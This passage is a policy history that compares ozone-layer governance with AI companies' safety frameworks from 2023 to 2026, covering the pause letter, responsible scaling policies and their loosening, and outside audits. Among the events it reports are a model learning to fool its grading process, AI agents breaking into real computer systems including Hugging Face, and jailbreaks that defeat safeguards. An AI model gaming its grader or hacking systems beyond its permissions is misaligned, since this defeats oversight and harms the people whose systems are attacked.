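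Ozone recovers slowly because some CFCs last for a century or more. The last full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that the layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

A single year's ozone hole depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. In November, NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, reported that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because unusually strong polar winds kept the air cold. Its scientists still expect recovery later this century, and estimate that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak.

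The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) puts the delay at about seven years. Some substitutes for the banned chemicals, the HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

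### Why the case may not carry over

People wanted cold food and cool cars, and CFCs were only one way to get them, so banning the chemicals did not require anyone to give up refrigeration, which kept growing. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, points out that ozone depletion suited a technological solution better than many environmental problems did, which gave the companies that controlled the technology a central role. When the dangerous thing is also what customers are buying, as with a more powerful weapon, there may be no substitute.

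Rich countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, by 2005. But American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no adequate replacement, and the parties granted exemptions for about another decade. The treaty's adjustment rule, reviews and trade measures were the same for methyl bromide as for other chemicals, which suggests that they could speed up tighter limits once those were affordable but could not make them affordable.

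The industry was also unusually small, dominated by fewer than half a dozen large producers, so negotiators knew whom they had to persuade. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that climate policy would be as easy, because the costs of cutting fossil fuels fall heavily on particular industries, which would resist.

Finally, scientists could measure the harm, and they could also detect cheating because CFCs leave clear evidence in the air, as few other technologies do. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, even though countries reported almost no production. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

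### The five questions

CFC production slowed, then almost stopped, first in rich countries and later in poorer ones, while the industries that had used CFCs kept growing.

The framework ended a business that European producers had fought to keep, and it denied DuPont the long transition the company had asked for.

Governments enforce the limits through national law and threaten countries outside the treaty with trade restrictions. They have often helped countries comply rather than punishing them. When Russia missed the 1996 deadline, foreign donors paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000. Companies strongly influenced the reviews but could not vote on the schedule.

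The limits on CFCs tightened in 1990 and again in 1992, and governments never reversed those cuts, though they allowed exemptions.

The rules tightened mainly because of new evidence about the risk. Competition also contributed, because the largest producer expected to gain from rules that bound its rivals too. In AI, competition later helped to loosen some companies' safety commitments.

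## AI in 2023: the pause letter and responsible scaling policies

The safety commitments that AI companies later loosened date from 2023, when tens of thousands of people asked the companies to stop training stronger models. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, has 31,810 signatures. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Six months later Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. People who wanted a pause soon argued about whether this promise made one more likely or was a substitute for it.

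### What the signatories asked for

The signatories asked every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to make future systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) confirms that the pause would not have covered AI research in general or products already on sale.

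The pause letter's six months did not fit well with its standard of proof, which, taken strictly, would have kept the labs waiting for years. Nobody in 2023 knew how to show beyond a reasonable doubt that a much stronger model was safe, and Anthropic wrote that September that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today".

The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, an auditing system, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. Governments could do all of this without anyone pausing. Because the signatories had requested a framework as well as a halt, it was easy to take up one request without the other.

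Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks and then director of the Quebec institute Mila, signed the pause letter, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, also signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

### What companies and governments did

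No leading developer announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. In May Google said it was training Gemini, its next large model, which it began to release in December. Musk started his own AI company, xAI. The computing power used to train the largest models kept growing about four- or fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, a six-month halt would have left the largest models with about half the computing power they would have had otherwise.

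Governments did not impose a moratorium either, but they began to act on the letter's other proposals. In July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies on testing and security. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In November Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and set up an institute to test models.

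### The idea of a responsible scaling policy

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, three days short of six months after the date on the letter. Anthropic (2023) credited the idea to Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, and to ARC Evals, a small group that tested models for dangerous abilities and soon became known as METR. The group published its own general account a week later, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR, 2023).

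In a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a developer states the level of AI capability its current safeguards can handle, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable. METR thought that in a good policy, the developer should name the dangerous capabilities, the safeguards they require and the tests that would give early warning. METR also thought the developer should say whether it was prepared to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and how outsiders could check that it was keeping its commitments.

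METR hoped responsible scaling policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. The two groups disagreed about when AI would become dangerous, but they might agree on what a developer should do if a particular warning sign appeared. Development would stop if the tests found danger, as the first group feared, and continue otherwise. METR also expected the policies to give companies and regulators practice with safety tests, which governments could later make compulsory.

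Anthropic organized its promises into AI safety levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for dangerous germs. It classed Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or could complete half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

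### From a warning sign to a pause

Anthropic promised to test models during training for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It would run the tests every time "effective compute" rose fourfold, and also every three months. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as extra computing power, so a developer could not avoid the tests by training more efficiently.

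The tests were supposed to give a warning when the model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If the danger begins at 600 units, the tests should give a warning at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, finds nothing, and tests it again at 396. The model is then past the warning point but still below 600, which leaves some room to continue training while the testers finish.

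If the tests react, the next step depends on what Anthropic finds:

| Finding | What Anthropic promised to do |
|---|---|
| The ASL-3 security measures are ready | Switch them on and continue training |
| They are not ready, but the tests were too cautious | Pause, write new tests, amend the policy, then continue |
| They are not ready, and the model is close to ASL-3 | Stay paused until they are in place |
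| The model is already past ASL-3 | Lock away the model and consider deleting it |

The security measures had to make it unlikely that criminals or terrorists could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and expensive for a government to do so. Releasing the model also required that leading experts spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each subject trying, and failing, to get dangerous help from it.

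This is much more specific than the promises in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Anthropic also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. But the calculation holds only if someone can place the warning point about a sixth of the way to the danger, and Anthropic admitted that nobody could put a firm upper limit on what a model could do. Outsiders also had no veto over Anthropic's staff, who would decide whether a test had been too cautious, or over its board, which could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic had created to help oversee the company.

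Anthropic left the next level, ASL-4, undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model. It expected its early guesses about higher levels to differ greatly from the final version.

### The clause about rivals

METR worried that careful developers would slow down while careless ones went ahead as fast as they could, so it suggested that a policy could let a developer continue past its own limits if rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and everything else had failed, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using this exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

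Anthropic wrote a narrower version. It could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help stop it. Anthropic would consult governments first and explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. In a footnote, it added that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own models to pose one.

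METR's clause addressed a real problem, because a pause by one company may achieve very little if a less careful rival reaches the same capability a few months later. But rivals in a competitive industry normally keep scaling, so a developer could find grounds for using the clause just when a pause would hurt it most. The main protection against misuse was embarrassment, since few executives would want to tell a government that their own product might cause a catastrophe. Governments that joined the Montreal Protocol could restrict trade with countries that stayed outside. AI companies had no such power over one another, and antitrust law might have prevented them from agreeing to pause together.

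### A compromise, or pauses done right

The policies divided people who had mostly agreed that AI could be extremely dangerous. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft its policy, defended them in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that anyone who wants a pause and not a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and that a responsible scaling policy is a way of writing that condition down. He thought companies would more readily accept strict limits on models that did not yet exist, because they would be giving up possible future profits and not present ones. Once most companies had made such promises, governments could impose them on the rest.

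Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, said that if it were up to him the world would pause immediately. He put the chance of something like a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built advanced AI soon and much as they were doing. But he feared that campaigners would end up with a partial pause, such as a ban in a few countries or a limit on large training runs that left companies free to improve their methods and build more chips. When it ended, AI might advance faster than ever. He called the policies a robustly good compromise with people who did not share his views. Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

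Christiano made a similar case in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold, and that even Anthropic's preliminary one made a pause more likely if safeguards could not keep up. But he wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, and that a global pause that also covered computing hardware production would reduce the risk further. He doubted that governments would agree to such a pause without much clearer evidence of danger.

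### What the critics objected to

Critics immediately objected to the name "responsible scaling policies". In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, complained that it implied that AI companies could scale responsibly and should normally continue to do so. He proposed "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead, in which a company would say when it would stop and when it would start again. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, preferred that name but pointed out that it didn't mention safeguards. Joe Collman noted that a "responsible fishing policy" implies that fishing will continue, and suggested removing "scaling" and calling the documents "responsible training and deployment policies".

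Christiano conceded that "responsible scaling policy" might be the wrong name, since people could reasonably object that a private company causing a 1 per cent risk of extinction is not being responsible. The name probably had less effect on what Anthropic would do than the critics thought, but more on how politicians understood the idea. By the time METR published its account, Britain's technology secretary and a California state senator were talking about responsible scaling. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, compared Anthropic's policy with the British government's new guidance on "responsible capability scaling".

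Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards, thought the companies had ignored how other dangerous industries manage risk. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, he argued that a developer should first state the probability of harm it considers acceptable, then show that its risk is lower. American nuclear regulators, for example, require a reactor design to have a chance of serious core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Anthropic gave no such figure, so nobody could say whether a model that passed its tests was safe enough. Campos also thought the clause about rivals, which he called the "white knight clause", made the commitments worthless. He suggested "Voluntary Safety Commitments" as a more honest name.

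He was right about the missing numbers, although any numbers in 2023 would have been largely guesswork. Engineers understand how a reactor fails far better than anyone then understood how a language model might fail. Still, outsiders can challenge a stated guess more easily than a phrase such as "substantially increase". IAPS gave an illustration in which a company would class a model as ASL-4 if its risk before safeguards exceeded one in 10,000 a year, with the ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower.

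Other critics cared more about the politics than the details. Under Hubinger's post, one reader complained that supporters of the policies seemed to be telling governments not to listen to people who wanted a moratorium and to trust industry to find a "pragmatic middle ground", a phrase from METR's first version, preserved in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*. The reader objected that this message made a moratorium sound extreme and unrealistic, and that it would become less realistic the more often respected groups said so. Some campaigners went further and accused supporters of hiding their belief that AI progress should already have stopped.

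METR revised the text on 26 October. It replaced "a pragmatic middle ground" with "broad appeal" and added that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks. A note explained that readers had worried that the original seemed to prefer conditional pauses to an immediate global one. METR also softened its claim that adopting a policy was a "strong and reliable signal" of good behaviour, writing instead that it "should ideally" be one. These were sensible corrections, but they came a month after the original and less than a week before the Bletchley summit.

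### Who has to prove what

Anthony Aguirre, who led the Future of Life Institute, replied to Hubinger that the letter's supporters wanted something stronger. He argued that a company that pauses until it believes its model is safe faces the same competitive pressure to resume as it faced not to pause. He therefore wanted outside organizations to make the decision. Developers should have to show them that a more powerful model was safe before building it, and should not build it if they could not.

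Anthropic's policy allows a developer to continue unless a test finds danger, while Aguirre's requires it to stop unless someone can demonstrate safety. They lead to opposite decisions only when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's policy allows a dangerous model to proceed if testers miss the dangerous ability. Aguirre's blocks, perhaps for decades, a harmless model that nobody can prove is safe, along with any medical or scientific benefits it might have brought.

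Much therefore depended on the quality of the tests. Hubinger had written that, with enough care, testers could measure a model's capabilities reliably. A commenter objected that people keep finding new ways to get more out of existing models, such as asking them to reason step by step, so a model may be more capable than its testers know. Hubinger replied that he had probably overstated this, but that the problem was manageable if developers restricted access to their strongest models. The objection was a good one, since Anthropic's buffer gave some protection against small surprises but not against an ability that nobody had thought to test.

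Aguirre's rule was safer if the chance of catastrophe was close to Karnofsky's range, but it needed governments to enforce it, and none were willing to in 2023. Anthropic's rule could take effect immediately, but its weakness was that the company designed the test, judged the result and decided how to respond.

### Was this absorption?

The signatories wanted a halt that included every major developer, which Anthropic could not have brought about by itself. It could still have joined the call, but instead it wrote that its goal was "not to prohibit development" of more dangerous models but to make their use safe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that the plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary".

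However, Anthropic promised an actual halt under stated conditions, so its policy is hard to class as either compromise or absorption. In the bay example, this would be like a licence for twenty salmon cages that requires the company to remove them if the seabed deteriorates, which is more than a code of practice. It is a compromise if the company would really remove the cages, but absorption if nobody ever finds the seabed bad enough to require removal.

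Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the commitment to pause. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, defended it in early 2026, writing that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies. The goals he listed were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

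The documents of 2023 partly support him. METR hoped to create urgency and prepare for regulation, and its clause about rivals shows that it did not expect careful companies to stop no matter what. Christiano wrote that the goal was to avoid ever being in a situation that required a pause. Anthropic told customers in its announcement that the policy would not disrupt its products, and described the threat of a pause mainly as an incentive to solve safety problems.

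But a pause was more central than Karnofsky's list suggests. METR expected good tests "to halt AI development" where they revealed dangerous capabilities, and said a policy might commit a company to an indefinite pause. Anthropic printed its promise to pause in bold type and expected its main commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints". A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The threat of a pause was also supposed to make companies hurry, and a company that did not intend to pause would have had much less reason to hurry.

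Karnofsky also wrote that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. METR's 2023 text fits that account better than Anthropic's own, which mentioned only an extreme emergency. Karnofsky acknowledged that people could easily have concluded that Anthropic had promised to pause on its own, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

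The demand for an immediate halt was absorbed, since companies kept training larger models and officials responded with tests, reports and summits. Anthropic's policy could have become a delayed compromise if the company had been willing to stop when its safeguards fell behind. Habryka and Greenblatt both called the policy an IOU because the most important decisions were still to come. They gave Anthropic about a 60 per cent chance of specifying its ASL-4 tests and at least some safeguards within two years, assuming no model reached ASL-3 first.

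### From Anthropic to Seoul

OpenAI published a similar document, its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It rated models' risk from low to critical in four areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI said it would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would not develop one further if the risk remained critical. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which it hoped to fully implement by early 2025.

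A few days later, at a summit in Seoul organized by South Korea and Britain, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. The signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Musk's xAI. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* also lists the French company Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

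In fourteen months, a conditional promise to stop had gone from nothing to a standard that companies on three continents had accepted, at least on paper. The same post welcomed the commitments but complained that public discussion was satisfied if a company had a safety plan, and almost ignored what the existing policies said or whether companies followed them. *The current state of RSPs*, written when the idea was just over a year old, still counted only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having something like an RSP. The other companies had until a summit in Paris in February 2025 to publish theirs, and each would choose its own thresholds.

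## What the AI companies' safety frameworks changed, 2023 to 2026

Meta published a safety framework shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, and xAI released a draft the same month. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. By March 2026 twelve companies had one, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. Some built safeguards they probably would not have built without a framework, and in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the training of a leading model partly because of its framework. But the companies could still rewrite their frameworks, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause that had set its policy apart.

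### What ASL-3 required

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not shown that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but it no longer felt able to make a good enough case that the risk was low. Anthropic's original policy allowed it to continue unless a predefined test found danger, but since October 2024 its staff had needed to make the case that a model was well short of a threshold. That is closer to the burden of proof Anthony Aguirre had asked for in 2023, though Anthropic still judged the case itself.

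The safeguards had to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights. To prevent misuse, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block those about making weapons. It also vetted users who needed exemptions and paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. One of its main measures against theft was to limit how fast data could leave its computers, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a file as large as the model's weights.

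Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives the best account of how Anthropic's policy affected its work on preventing jailbreaks. He joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, and he believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like it. Researchers gave priority to the classifiers that block harmful requests largely because the policy required results. Much of the remaining work was coordination. Product teams had to install the classifiers and run them cheaply, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and companies that sold Claude on their own platforms had to run the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal backed by Anthropic's leaders made it harder for them to put the work off.

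Karnofsky is an insider describing his own project, but he also wanted to replace the old policy, so he had some reason to play down its achievements. He is unsure whether jailbreak resistance on these few topics was worth all the effort, and nobody has measured whether that resistance prevented any harm. More than nine months after switching on the safeguards, and after a large randomized trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk had been high.

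Karnofsky thinks the effect on security was mixed. The policy led Anthropic to hire and build more, but it also drew attention to the theft of model weights, perhaps away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required that even a skilled employee with authorized access be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had.

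Anthropic settled that disagreement on 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, by removing sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its security standard had to protect against. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the biological danger required many people to have access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft, and few employees could carry out a theft anyway. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it a year earlier. The timing suggests that the company met its standard by narrowing it as well as by improving security.

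OpenAI took similar steps in June 2025, strengthening its safeguards and expanding its testing as its models approached the "high" threshold for biology in its Preparedness Framework. Several companies now use classifiers to guard against the use of their models for biological weapons, so Anthropic's hope that its rivals would copy its safeguards has partly come true.

### Models that companies delayed, restricted or withheld

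A framework caused a delay only if the company would otherwise have gone ahead, and most of the known cases have another explanation. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model that anyone could download, saying it needed more time for safety tests, and released it on 5 August. Before the release, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks, and concluded that it stayed below the framework's "high" threshold. But a company might well have hesitated without a framework, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

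In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because people might exploit it, as FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI's Cybersecurity-Focused GPT-5.4-Cyber Model Marks Strategic Shift in Capability-Gating* (2026) reported. The danger was the model's skill at hacking. This was probably the most visible act of restraint by any of the companies up to then, but Anthropic's safety framework, the RSP, can hardly have been the cause, because the company had removed every reference to cyber operations from it two months earlier.

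Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several times when the company also slowed its own work. In February 2026 it threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to fool the process that graded it. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models learn by trial and error) for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. After its models broke into real computer systems during tests that summer, it paused the riskier environments for several weeks. The company attributed these decisions to flawed training, growing security risks and the break-ins, and did not cite a threshold in the RSP.

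The strongest case for a framework's influence is Astra, OpenAI's next large model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

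OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The reasons it gave were Astra's possible rating and a July incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company.

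The order of events helps to separate the effects of the break-in from those of the rating. OpenAI stopped its models from running code in its research clusters immediately after the break-in, before it had rated Astra. On 7 August, because of the rating, it began to monitor every use of Astra with outside tools and required its strictest security for work on the model. Much of that work stopped until engineers could move it to more secure systems. The monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored, so the rating both delayed OpenAI's work and raised its costs. The two-week pause probably had both causes, though OpenAI might have ordered it even without the rating.

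OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed on 3 September that Astra had reached the critical level, and the company released Astra the same day, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations got access first and that paying customers were due to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. It can argue that it kept its promise, since it wrote stricter security requirements before it resumed the paused work. But OpenAI itself decided that those requirements were good enough, and it had already said it would revise the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

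Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but said AI needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The 2023 frameworks were meant to make such decisions predictable.

There is less public evidence of restraint at the other three companies. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before it published the model's safety information. xAI released Grok 4 that July but did not publish a safety report until August.

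### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic loosened its policy in steps. In October 2024 it extended the interval between required tests from three months to six. It also dropped the requirement for tests to give warning at a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute, because nobody knew how to predict that reliably. At the same time it admitted to small breaches of the old rules: it had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define each new level of tests before it reached the level below. Habryka and Greenblatt had called the policy an IOU largely because of that promise.

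The larger change came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | If rivals were less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its ability to build models outran its safeguards | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Whenever it lacked safeguards that kept risk acceptable | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
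| 3.0, February 2026 | If it had a "highly capable" model and either a clear lead or rivals that all had strong safeguards | No promise to delay |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, but it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too | No promise to delay |

In 2023 Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause the scaling" of its models or delay their release. The current version of its safety framework requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or strong evidence that every rival is careful. One careless company in a close race is therefore enough to remove the duty to delay. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all about to build a highly capable model, and Anthropic has no clear lead. If two of the rivals can show that their models are safe but the third publishes nothing, Anthropic lacks strong evidence that all three are careful and has no duty to delay.

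The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If computing power and better methods together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the speed would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold gain. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI tools only keep progress from slowing, however much they contribute. Under that definition, AI could be doing most of the research before the promise to delay applied.

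Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but weakened its promises about more powerful models. It promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. But protecting model weights from theft by a capable state, for example, went from a promise to a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped a promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would make a written case that it had controlled the risks. Two weeks earlier, the company had said that ruling out this ability was "becoming increasingly difficult". It had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, which was part of what the old rule would have required.

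In exchange, Anthropic added a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and in them the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic justifies a decision partly by the risks that rivals already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The roadmap's goals are not binding. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of them. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic had replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects.

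Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a model is highly capable and the public report leaves out important information. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic stopped promising to show the full report to all staff with ordinary clearance and instead promised to show it to at least 200 employees. Most of these changes affect who is told about a risk, and none lets an outsider stop a model.

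### A broken promise or a badly designed rule

Anthropic blamed a collective action problem. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes in its policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as telling TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

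Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, gives more weight to bad design. A rule requiring a pause at a certain capability put "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to conclude that their models lacked it. He does not think they judged unreasonably, but he felt the pressure. He also thinks nobody could have met the highest security standards within the next two years without pausing, perhaps for years, and that pausing alone would have looked like a false alarm. The evidence of danger was too ambiguous to persuade governments. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would create agreement about the risk, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one.

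In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke a promise that other people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger telling a critic in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", and calling the critic's doubts lazy. Habryka told him that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz thinks this impression brought the company recruits and goodwill. He credits Anthropic with admitting the change before it had to act on it, but expects rivals to find it easier to break their own promises. He also complains that Anthropic's leaders blamed a lack of political will after doing little to create it.

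Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version, mainly because a company without a pause commitment is more likely to release a model that is too dangerous. They changed their minds because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They still object that Anthropic is "grading its own homework". They suggest it could have promised minimum spending on its safety goals or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability.

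These readings are compatible. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people should hold the company to account for having made the promise. Karnofsky's point about pressure is the best argument for the change, but it is at least as good an argument for having outsiders judge the tests, since a company may be tempted to misjudge a result that could stop its work. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, a regulator could act on the inspectors' findings whether or not the owner agreed. Anthropic recommends outside judges of this kind for the whole industry, but has not agreed to obey any unilaterally.

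Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI's two-week pause six months later is a partial counterexample. Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. A pause of several weeks in part of its training probably does not meet that condition.

### What other companies wrote about rivals

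OpenAI made its promises depend on competitors before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

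Google DeepMind had gone further that February. It wrote that some safeguards have much less value to society unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic reached much the same position a year later. Under the thresholds in its 2025 framework, Meta counts a danger only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so the model can pass more easily if a rival's can already do the same harm.

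xAI's framework of August 2025 has a different weakness. It uses numbers, which should make it easier to check, but one of them requires only that a model lie less than half the time on a particular test of honesty.

Clauses about rivals rest on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to an existing danger. Suppose a rival's unguarded model carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a second such model would raise it to 6 per cent. The second company can truthfully say that it adds only one percentage point, and that stopping would leave most of the danger in place. But if five companies each add a point by the same reasoning, the total reaches 10 per cent, even though each decision looked small. OpenAI's clause guards against this better than the others because it requires the company to consider the overall risk and to say publicly that it is using the exception.

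### What outside audits found

Auditors have mostly had to rely on public documents. In August 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored 16 companies on their promises to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights but doesn't disclose this would also score zero, so the scores depend on what companies disclose as much as on what they do.

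Two organizations have rated companies on risk management more generally:

| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 22% | D |
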